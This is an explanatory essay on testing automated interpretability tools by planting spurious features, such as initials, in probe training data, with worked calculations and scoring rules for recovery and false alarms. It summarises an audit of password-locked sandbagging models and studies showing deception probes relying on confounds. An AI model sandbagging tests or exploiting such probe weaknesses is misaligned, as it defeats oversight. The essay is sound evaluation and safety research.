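# Planted spurious features as a test of automated concept discovery in probes

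## Probes, spurious features and concept discovery

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of a text or image from a neural network's internal activity when processing it. Researchers use automated concept discovery to try to identify what a probe responds to and describe it in words.

Suppose an engineer wants a probe that flags deceptive text. She collects 1,000 passages, half deceptive and half honest, and by accident every deceptive passage ends in a full stop and no honest one does. Her probe separates the two halves perfectly, but it may have learned something about deception or only to detect full stops. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar pattern in a real dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often.

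A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. That list is an activation, a vector x with d entries, where d commonly runs to thousands. A linear probe has one weight for each entry and an offset b, and it computes

p(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here y = 1 stands for "deceptive". Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a deceptive passage and −log(1 − p) for an honest one. The engineer then picks a threshold above which the probe flags a passage. She also has to choose which token's activation to use. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token's, which would be a problem here because the last token of every deceptive passage would be the full stop. Averaging the score over all tokens is another common choice.

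Probes need little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that contributed to probes that now screen users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Knowing what a probe responds to therefore matters for practical as well as scientific reasons.

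The full stop in the engineer's data is a spurious feature, or confound, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the property the label stands for. A probe relies on a feature if the probe's output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

The usual way to check a classifier is to measure its accuracy on labelled examples held out from training. This does not help the engineer, because her held-out passages come from the same collection and contain the same accidental correlation.

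Suppose the activation has the form x = d·u + s·v + r, where d is 1 for a deceptive passage and 0 for an honest one, s is 1 if the passage ends in a full stop and 0 if not, u and v are the directions in which the network represents the two features, and r is everything else. Leaving r aside, the probe's score w·x + b equals d(w·u) + s(w·v) + b. In the engineer's data d always equals s, so the training loss depends only on the sum w·u + w·v, and any way of dividing that sum between the two features fits equally well. With the common penalty on the squared length of w, and with u and v at right angles, w·u and w·v are proportional to the squared lengths of u and v.

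If the full-stop direction is twice as long as the deception direction, the full stop contributes four fifths of the score. With balanced classes the threshold sits halfway, so the probe classifies an honest passage with a full stop as deceptive and a deceptive passage without one as honest. Held-out accuracy is still 100%, because the data contain neither kind of passage. Real activations are messier, but the data would still lack these passages.

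Real associations are also rarely perfect. Suppose 5% of the passages in each half break the pattern. A probe that responds only to the full stop now has 95% accuracy. Its AUC (also written AUROC) is also 0.95 if ties count as half. AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Both numbers look fine, but the probe's worst-group accuracy is zero. This is the lowest accuracy in any group after splitting the test examples by both label and spurious feature.

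The difference can be large on standard data too. Waterbirds is an image dataset in which most land birds appear on land backgrounds and most water birds on water. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into one space, gets 84.2% on average on Waterbirds without any training on it and 35.2% on the worst group. This result is for a whole classifier, not a probe. But to measure worst-group accuracy, someone must already have thought of splitting the data by the background, or by the full stop.

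Lie-detection probes have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) took linear probes from earlier work and tested them on answers that a model gave either as a helpful assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. The system prompt, which sets the role, was enough to predict which answers were false, and most probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. When the researchers placed true and false answers under the same role-play prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Losing a helpful cue would only lower the AUC to 0.5. A score well below that suggests the probe was tracking something that now predicted the wrong label, and in the changed data the true answers were indeed less likely than the false ones and disobeyed the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception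 probes with an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text shifted.

### Named tests and open discovery

If a colleague had asked the engineer about full stops, she could have taken a few hundred passages, added or removed the final full stop, and seen within an afternoon whether the probe's output changed. This is a named test, meaning that the auditor knows in advance which feature to check.

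Von Klinski and colleagues built three such tests, each around a feature they suspected. In one, the model gets a sum, "What is 7+6?", and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience to the instruction rather than truth ranks the wrong answer higher. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception generally ranked answers backwards. The other two tests separate truth from how likely the model considers an answer to be, and from what the character it is playing believes.

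The same study shows the limits of named tests. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.171 under the shared role-play prompt. None of the suspected features explains that score, and the researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain.

Finding spurious features nobody has thought of requires open discovery, in which the auditor must propose the feature without being given its name or a list containing only it. The final check can be the same as before, but the auditor first needs a candidate to test. Deceptive and honest passages might differ in length, tense, vocabulary, source website, or some combination of these that no single word covers, and nobody can vary a feature they have not thought of. Training more probes does not solve this problem. *Open Problems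 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that a probe needs labelled data for its concept, so it can only find concepts somebody was already looking for. The paper adds that activations have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are a considerable risk.

### Where the candidates come from

Dictionary methods start from activations alone. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form an encoder computes z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Training minimises

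‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i,

so the SAE has to reproduce the activation while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry, with its column of W_d as a direction, is a latent. The dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used held from about 16,000 to a million latents. Putting x̂ in place of x in the probe's formula turns w·x into a sum of terms z_i(w·d_i), one per latent, plus a constant, which shows how much each latent adds to the score.

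The output is a ranked list of numbered latents, which still need names. Usually a language model names each latent from the texts on which it is most active, and it can get the name wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dictionary may also lack a latent for the feature that matters.

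Non-negative matrix factorisation, an older related method, approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One holds concept vectors and the other holds the amount of each concept in each example. Unlike an SAE, it cannot find more directions than the activation has dimensions. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses it to look for biases in a classifier. The method shifts a misclassified example's activation in the direction that would correct the error, then compares the concepts present before and after. Concepts that repeatedly disappear from false positives or appear in false negatives after the shift become candidate biases. The method works without labels for the bias, but it requires misclassified examples, and the engineer's probe makes no errors on the audit data.

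Another approach ranks a vocabulary of concepts against the probe's weights. BEE, the method of Păduraru and colleagues, requires an embedding model like CLIP, which gives words and inputs vectors in the same space. A linear probe on that space starts with each class's weights equal to the embedding of the class name, and training moves them. BEE then extracts keywords from the texts or from image captions, drops those related to a class, and scores each remaining concept c for class k as

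w_k·M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′·M(c),

where M(c) is the concept's embedding. The output is a short list of words for each class, such as "firemen" for fire trucks. Because BEE inspects weights and not errors, it can work where the data hold no counterexamples, which is just the engineer's situation. It would probably still miss her full stop, since a keyword extractor is unlikely to return punctuation. And the middle layers of a language model do not come with a ready-made embedding for every word in the vocabulary.

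Language models can also propose hypotheses directly, by taking a set of examples, perhaps with the classifier's outputs, and listing candidate features in plain words. In *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with whole text classifiers, a language model generates the candidates, ordinary code checks which texts contain each feature, and a separate stage tests whether the feature has a causal effect on the classifier. Separating these steps is sensible because a language model shown two sets of texts can easily describe a difference the classifier ignores. Language models can help test hypotheses too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used one to look for counterexamples to the claim that certain latents track reasoning, and classified none of the 248 latents it examined this way as genuine reasoning features.

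An agent goes further because it is a language model that can run experiments, look at the results and choose what to try next. Given a goal and access to the system under study, it returns a finding and the experiments behind it. The goal determines how open the search is. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a tool called FeatureFinder. In its main benchmark, a user asks for features related to a particular language, and the tool returns candidates that can be checked against the texts that activate them most. The user names the concept but not the internal features to look at, so the task is closer to a named test than to open discovery.

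Finally, reader models are language models trained to describe activations in plain words or answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one or more activations into the reader's own processing at marked positions in a prompt, next to a question. They trained the reader on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden system prompts, yes/no classification, and guessing the words before or after the captured activations. The wording of the question matters a great deal for an audit, because "Is this sentiment positive?" names the feature, unlike a question about what a set of activations has in common.

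*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that explains activations without being given a question about them. One language model turns an activation h into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and the two train together to minimise the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The descriptions are readable prose with no fixed vocabulary, which seems ideal for open discovery.

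The prose can be false, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that got the theme of a text right but invented details, such as a particular king in a passage about his dynasty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle's answer does not indicate the oracle's confidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a reader may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. In the engineer's case, such a reader might correctly report that the passages end in full stops without showing whether her probe uses them.

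An ordinary probe has no answer key for judging these tools. If a tool identifies a feature, a named test can check it. If the tool finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the tool may have missed it. An experimenter can create an answer key by deliberately putting a spurious feature into the training data and confirming that the probe relies on it. The experimenter can then test whether the tool finds the feature without being told what it is.

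## Planting a feature and confirming that the probe uses it

Suppose an experimenter wants to test a discovery tool on a deception probe where she already knows the right answer. She takes 2,000 passages, half of them deceptive, and picks a feature unrelated to deception, such as the initials "J.R." on a line at the end. A short script should be able to add or delete the feature without changing any other word, because she will later need pairs of passages that differ only in that feature. It also helps if the feature never occurs in the original data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted features in whole text classifiers rather than probes, and used tokens absent from the original data so that no original example could contradict the planted rule.

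She then ties the initials to the label with an agreement rate q. With probability q, the script adds the initials to a deceptive passage and leaves them out of an honest one. Otherwise it does the reverse. At q = 1 the initials predict the label perfectly, and at q = 0.5 they carry no information about it.

Next she trains the probe and a clean twin, which is the same probe trained on the same passages without the planted association. The simplest way to train the twin is to leave the initials out entirely, as Bastings and colleagues did. I expect a twin with q = 0.5 to be the better control for a probe, because the initials appear equally often in both classes of its training data, so it can learn to ignore them.

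As with the full stops, only passages where the planted feature and the label disagree (deceptive passages without initials and honest passages with them) can show which of the two the probe tracks. At q = 1 the held-out data contain no such passages, but the script can make them.

The flip rate measures the size of the effect. The experimenter takes the held-out passages without initials that the probe does not classify as deceptive, adds the initials, and calculates the share that the probe now classifies as deceptive. If 285 of 380 passages change classification, the flip rate is 75%. She then repeats the test with the clean twin. If the twin's flip rate is 2%, the planted association accounts for almost all of the effect. If it is 50%, the initials change many classifications even without the planted association, and only the difference between the two rates is due to it.

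Without this check, the experimenter can't tell whether a failed audit is the tool's fault. Suppose the probe averages activations over the 300 tokens of each passage. The initials may barely change that average, and the probe may learn to rely on other features instead. A tool that doesn't report the initials would then be correct, but the experimenter would record a miss. If a tool did report them, perhaps because it noticed the pattern in the training passages, she would credit it with finding reliance that doesn't exist. She should therefore set a minimum flip rate in advance and exclude any probe that falls below it.

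### A worked example

Let y be +1 for a deceptive passage and −1 for an honest one, in equal numbers, and let s be +1 if the initials are present and −1 if not, with s = y at probability q. Reduce the activation to two coordinates, one for the target and one for the planted feature:

x_t = a·y + e_t and x_c = b·s + e_c,

where e_t and e_c are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

A linear discriminant is a classifier whose weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. In the target coordinate, half that difference is a. In the planted coordinate, it is b(2q − 1), because s averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 among deceptive passages.

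Within a class, x_t has variance 1. The variance of x_c is larger, because some passages in the class have the initials and some do not. Since s² is always 1, the variance of s within a class is 1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q), and x_c has variance 1 + 4b²q(1 − q). The two coordinates are uncorrelated within a class, so each weight is the mean difference divided by the variance, and

w_c / w_t = b(2q − 1) / (a[1 + 4b²q(1 − q)]).

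The results below are for a = 1 and b = 3, so the activation represents the initials three times as strongly as deception. The flip rate is for honest passages.

| q | w_c / w_t | Accuracy overall | Where plant and label agree | Where they disagree | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 95% | 99.8% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 92% | 99% | 27% | 73% |
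| 0.7 | 0.14 | 86% | 92% | 72% | 22% |
| 0.5 (clean twin) | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0% |

At q = 0.9 the planted coordinate has slightly more than half the weight of the target coordinate. But adding the initials shifts the score 1.7 times as far as turning an honest passage into a deceptive one, because the initials move their coordinate by 2b = 6, while deception moves its own by only 2a = 2. Anyone who audits a probe by reading its weights therefore has to multiply each weight by how far the feature moves the activation.

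The probe is also working properly. Using both coordinates gives 92%, compared with 84% for the target coordinate alone and 90% for the planted one alone, so using both is an improvement while the association holds. As more passages break the rule, the ratio of weights falls much faster than the probe's reliance on the planted feature. Letting 5% of passages break it cuts the ratio from 3 down to 1 but lowers the flip rate only from 99% to 92%, so an experimenter can make the plant less blatant and still have a probe that depends on it heavily.

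Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gives the same ratio at q = 1 with unlimited data. When q is below 1, it gives somewhat different numbers because the planted coordinate's distribution has two peaks within each class, so the linear discriminant is no longer exactly the right model.

### Checking the plant in real classifiers

Bastings and colleagues ran perhaps the cleanest check that a classifier uses a planted feature. They took random examples from three datasets (two of film reviews, one of toxic comments), inserted special tokens, and set each label by the token, regardless of the text. Adding these examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. They then tested the classifiers on examples that all contained planted tokens and were labelled by them. Classifiers trained with the planted tokens got at least 99.7% right, while those trained without them got 50%. Since the rest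 of the text has no bearing on the labels in this test, only the planted tokens can explain the difference. Accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

This is a forceful way to plant a feature, because many of the added examples have labels that contradict their text. The classifiers, BERT and an older recurrent network called an LSTM, could also change their internal representations during training, while a probe has to work with the activations as they are. For example, one planted rule depended on which of two tokens came first, and a linear probe could learn it only if the activations already reflected the order.

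Experiments on images use similar checks. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) stamps symbols on chest X-rays so that about 81% of training images have marks matching the label, 9% have marks contradicting it and 10% have none. It then builds one test set with the mark on every positive image and another with the mark on every negative image. A classifier that relies on the mark does very well on one and very badly on the other. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) trains classifiers on sets where 100%, 75% or 50% of positive images have the shortcut, removes it from the test images with a generative model, and measures how far the predictions move. If they move further for classifiers trained on the more biased sets, those classifiers have learned the shortcut. Varying q this way is useful for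 probes too, because an edit that merely damages the input should affect all the classifiers about equally.

The most direct evidence for language-model probes comes from Klein (2026), *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Klein trained linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and resampled existing texts, rather than inserting anything, so that a chosen feature agreed with the label 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Some probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with the subject's gender as the spurious feature. Others predicted the sentiment of product reviews, with either negation or first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the spurious feature. First-person words come closest to a planted feature because they are almost unrelated to sentiment in the natural data, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones.

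Klein measures reliance as the average change in score when an edit changes only the spurious feature, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes. The worked example at q = 0.9 gives 1.7 on this scale. At the same agreement rate, first-person edits gave 0.11 to 0.22 for the Qwen probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best, and gender edits gave 0.09 to 0.42. On restaurant reviews, where the target was the opinion of the service and the spurious feature was the opinion of the food, the range was 0.54 to 0.83. As a control, swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Probes with equivalent AUC can therefore differ several-fold in how much they rely on the same planted feature, so the experimenter has to measure reliance in each probe she intends to audit.

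A probe trained at an agreement rate of 0.5 is in effect the clean twin. At that rate, the average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes on biographies and product reviews, which is good evidence that the association in the training data had caused the reliance. On restaurant reviews, the shift remained as high as 0.28 for some Qwen probes. Klein attributes part of this to the large overlap between the directions for food and service in the activations (their cosine is between 0.65 and 0.83). A twin can therefore respond to a feature that didn't predict the label in its training data. Initials at the end of a passage are less likely to cause this problem than hedging, for example, which a network may well represent close to deception.

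Planting a feature by script is also less likely to cause unintended changes than editing natural language. Two other language models reviewed Klein's accepted negation edits and judged that 12% to 22% had also changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text.

Breaking an association can also be informative. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a lie-detection probe with examples in which the instruction conflicts with the truth, it got a perfect AUC on all three confounder tests. It also scored 0.976 under the shared role-play prompt, which supports their view that confounds had skewed some of the earlier probes.

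### Which planted features win

The worked example gives the values of a and b, but in a real network the experimenter does not know how strongly the activations represent the planted feature compared with the target. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, measured this for 37 text features, including lying, sycophancy, Spanish, capital letters and a nonsense word inserted once.

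Each contest pits two features against each other at q = 1. For example, when the features are language and code, one class is Spanish code and the other is English prose, and the test passages are Spanish prose and English code. There are 663 workable pairs of features, and each is run with the correlation in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. The contests test three classifiers: a fully fine-tuned model, a probe on activations averaged over the passage, and a probe on the last token of a prompt that asks which category the passage belongs to.

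The outcomes were regular enough that a single score per feature, similar to a chess rating, predicted the winner of a held-out pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. The weakest included lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI. This is a problem for anyone building a deception probe, because the probe would use many accidental features over deception if they predicted the label equally well. The regularity also makes it easier for experimenters to choose a feature to plant.

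For the averaged probe, a feature's strength depended almost entirely on how far the feature moved the average activation, as the simple model of the full-stop probe predicts. Planted strings and capital letters fitted this pattern as well as natural features did. Fine-tuned models followed it less closely, and inserted marks in particular influenced them far more than the averaged activations would suggest.

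As a result, probes and fine-tuned models only partly agree. The rank correlation between the averaged probe's ranking and the fine-tuned model's was 0.63. In three other models, probes on the last token of the prompt came closer to the fine-tuned ranking, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for averaged probes. So an experimenter cannot assume that a planted feature that dominates a fine-tuned classifier, such as a single inserted token, will also dominate a probe that averages over a long passage.

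Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the averaged probe's log-odds by only about 0.22 on average, whereas clear wins had margins of 5 to 20. This changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. If the probe does not use a planted feature, it is probably better to choose another feature than to exaggerate the first.

When the experiments added passages that broke the perfect association, the effect depended on the number of those passages rather than their share of the data, for both probes and fine-tuning. The formula above, in which only the share matters, assumes unlimited data, but a probe with thousands of weights and a modest training set may be able to fit individual exceptions. An experimenter should therefore report the number of passages that break the planted rule as well as q.

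These results need some caution because AI tools did much of the coding without detailed human review. The researcher behind the experiments puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. The probe ranking carried over almost unchanged to four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But the researcher's main worry is the pipeline that generated the passages, and a fault there could easily produce the same ranking in every model.

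### Similar accuracy without the target

A more extreme test is to leave the target out of the training data. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) did this in *Probing the Probes* with probes on ResNet50, an image classifier. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to separate the first probe's false positives, which were images without the object that it had wrongly flagged, from ordinary negatives. The second probe for horses, for example, was trained without any images labelled as containing a horse.

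On average, the ordinary probes scored 81% and the deliberately misaligned ones scored 74%. Their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, two objects that tend to appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations account for a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy.

I don't think this follows from the comparison alone. Suppose a probe reads only x_t and relies on nothing spurious. Its false positives are the negatives whose noise pushes x_t over the threshold. A second probe trained on them would also learn to read x_t, and would recognise the real object quite well. Similar accuracies and weights could therefore appear without any spurious feature.

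Their test with backgrounds is more convincing. When they kept the objects but replaced the backgrounds with random images, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from about 83% to 55%, barely above guessing. These probes probably depended on the backgrounds, because probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59% on the same pictures. The unnatural look of the composite pictures could still explain part of the ordinary probes' fall.

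### How few planted examples are enough

A planted feature does not have to be common in the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) trained image classifiers on sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, after adding a pattern, such as a small mark or random noise over the whole image, to a few images of one class. With ten classes, their spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. This is looser than the flip rate, since the predicted class need not change.

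With the strongest noise pattern, planting only one to three images raised the score significantly. Patterns spread over the whole picture generally had more effect than small ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% however many images had the pattern. The effect was less reliable with natural contexts such as autumn or water, where ten examples made a significant difference in five of nine trials.

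The discriminant calculation helps explain why so few can suffice. Let the pattern appear in a fraction γ of one class and never in the other, and let it move its coordinate by b against noise of variance σ². Its weight is then proportional to

γb / [σ² + ½γ(1 − γ)b²].

If γ is small but γb² is still much larger than σ², the γ in the numerator cancels the one in the denominator and the weight is about 2/b, however rare the pattern is. Yang and colleagues find the same kind of abrupt jump just above γ = 0 in their analysis of linear regression when the pattern is strong compared with the noise. A corner pixel that is black in every ordinary image has no noise, so a few images in which it is bright can give it a substantial weight.

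Probes may be harder to influence this way. Few directions in a language model's activations are likely to vary as little as the black corner of an image, and the usual penalty on large weights acts like extra noise in the formula. Yang and colleagues found that such a penalty lowered the spurious score in their networks but did not remove the effect. They also found that the noise patterns reduced accuracy even in networks trained without planted images. Without such a network for comparison, an experimenter could mistake that drop for reliance on the planted feature.

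## How recovery is scored and how false recovery arises

The experimenter now has a deception probe that relies on the initials "J.R." and a clean twin that does not. She gives the probe to an auditor, which may be a person, a program or a language model, and the auditor reports that the probe responds to personal sign-offs. Whether this counts as finding the initials depends on the matching rule. She should write that rule before she reads the report, because afterwards almost any remark about how a passage ends will look close enough.

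A report counts as a recovery if it satisfies the scoring rule. The recovery is false if the report satisfies the rule for some reason other than the tool detecting that the probe relies on the planted feature. A lucky guess can produce the same sentence as a real detection, so only the set-up of the audit can distinguish them.

### What to settle before the audit

In open discovery, the auditor does not get the feature's name, but the experimenter must decide whether to tell it what the probe is for, show it the training passages, or reveal that a feature has been planted. Knowing that a feature has been planted makes the task easier than real auditing, because the auditor can keep searching until it finds something odd. Mixing planted probes with matched clean probes under neutral labels removes much of this advantage.

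Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set rules of this kind for an audit of whole language models. One team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging: they performed below their ability on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify these two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models, and a referee judged the outcome. To win, the second team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%, and its evidence for each accusation had to score at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

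A matching rule for features is harder to write. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give one for image classifiers with planted blindspots, which are groups of images that the classifier gets wrong. The tools they study return sets of images. A returned set S belongs to a planted group G if

|S ∩ G| / |S| ≥ λ_p,

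and the tool has found G if the sets that belong to it together contain at least a share λ_r of its images. The threshold λ_p rejects sets that consist mostly of something else. The threshold λ_r rejects sets that are too narrow, such as "zebras with people" when the classifier fails on all zebras.

This rule also applies to written reports. Someone who does not know about the initials could read 200 new passages, half of which have them, and mark the ones that fit the report's description. Suppose "personal sign-offs" fits 125 passages, including all 100 with initials. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%. "Informal writing" might fit 90 passages, 50 of them with initials. Its precision would be 56% and its recall 50%, about the same as for an unrelated description. With both thresholds at 75%, only "personal sign-offs" passes.

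Plumb and colleagues also calculate a false discovery rate, the share of returned sets that belong to no planted group. They can do this because they generate all their images and know every blindspot. An experimenter who plants initials in real passages doesn't know every feature the probe relies on. If the tool also reports that the probe relies on passage length, that may be true, and she needs a specific test to find out.

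When the tool returns numbered SAE latents, the rule can match them to the planted feature by their directions or by when they are active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly, two latents can have the same direction but unrelated activity, or the same activity but directions at right angles.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how ignoring the sign when comparing directions can produce a false match. Bal trained a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, then trained an SAE on its activations. For all 22 features, the SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true one. But for two features, the matching latent was never active in 500 samples that contained the feature, although the cosines were above 0.999. The network had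 stored pairs of features as opposite directions along one axis, and a latent can only be active on one side of that axis. Because the comparison ignored the sign, a latent pointing the opposite way from a feature still counted as a match. This is a small model by one independent researcher, so the rate is weak evidence about real SAEs, but the problem is easy to fix. The rule should require that the latent becomes more active when the script adds the initials to a passage.

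### Hits and false alarms

The experimenter should run the same audit on clean twins, with the same settings, limit on candidates and judge. Suppose the report matches the initials for 16 of 20 planted probes and for 6 of 20 twins. The hit rate is then 80% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. How much a report should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio of the two:

odds after the report = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

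If someone runs the tool on 100 ordinary deception probes, 20 of which rely on initials, it will report initials for 16 of those 20 and for 24 of the other 80. A reported probe then has a 40% chance of relying on initials. That is twice the 20% base rate, but the report is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 30%, the chance would be 80%. A tool that reported initials for every probe would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its reports would carry no information.

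The sandbagging game shows why counting only hits is misleading. In the first phase, the auditing team accused one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones. The ratio of its hit rate (0.5) to its false-alarm rate (1.0) was 0.5, so an accusation was weak evidence of innocence. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate. The harmless models were still a useful check, because the first team had trained two of them to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Without the harmless models, the result would have looked like a partial success.

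Small samples limit how precisely both rates can be estimated. If a tool recovers the planted feature in all ten independent trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its hit rate is the p that solves p¹⁰ = 0.05, or about 74%. If it raises no false alarms on ten clean twins, the corresponding upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 26%. At these bounds, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate is only 2.9, so a report raises the probability that the probe relies on a feature from a prior of 20% to just 42%. Lowering the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 5% takes 59 clean twins without a false alarm.

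The trials must also be independent. Ten runs of a tool on the same probe mostly measure how consistent the tool is, and ten probes with the same planted initials measure how well it finds initials. To support a claim about planted features in general, the trials need to cover different features in different datasets.

If the tool scores each feature numerically, a smaller number of controls can at least rule out chance for one probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a finding with the same analysis of networks that cannot contain the mechanism, and notes that with B such comparisons the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If the initials score higher for the planted probe than for each of 20 twins trained on fresh samples, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

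### Chance matches in long lists

Suppose a tool returns 20 candidates, and each has a 5% chance of matching the planted feature by luck. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each candidate's chance would have to be below about 0.26%. Candidates in a real list often overlap, which makes the chance of at least one match smaller than calculated here, but it is hard to know by how much.

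A simple way to measure false recovery is to compare each probe's list of candidates with the features planted in other probes. If one probe has planted initials, another a nonsense word and a third capital letters, the experimenter can check how often the first probe's list matches the nonsense word or the capital letters. Unless the first probe happens to rely on those features too, any matches must come from luck or a loose matching rule. She can do this for the top candidate, the top five and the top 20, and use the results to choose how many candidates to count.

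This check would also catch latents that match nearly everything. When Bal compared 83 concepts with the latents of a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A tool that kept returning one of these could appear to recover many different planted features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations in the photographs. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. It correlates the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with many components of the model's activations, and some of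 the correlations are nominally significant.

The usual corrections for multiple comparisons remove such results, but they do not solve every problem. A probe trained on the random BERT's activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the words. The suitable baseline for a trained network is therefore a random network rather than chance.

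### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this kind of comparison to SAEs. They began with artificial data so that they would know the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible. For each true direction, they recorded the highest cosine similarity with any latent.

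When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every example, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic setting, where some directions were far more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

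For the planted initials, this result is a reason to expect misses more than false recoveries. "J.R." at the end of a passage is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text may well have no latent for it, even if its reconstructions are good.

Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three baselines with partly random components:

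- The Frozen Decoder keeps the latents' directions at random values and trains the rest.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the weights that determine what activates each latent at random values, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

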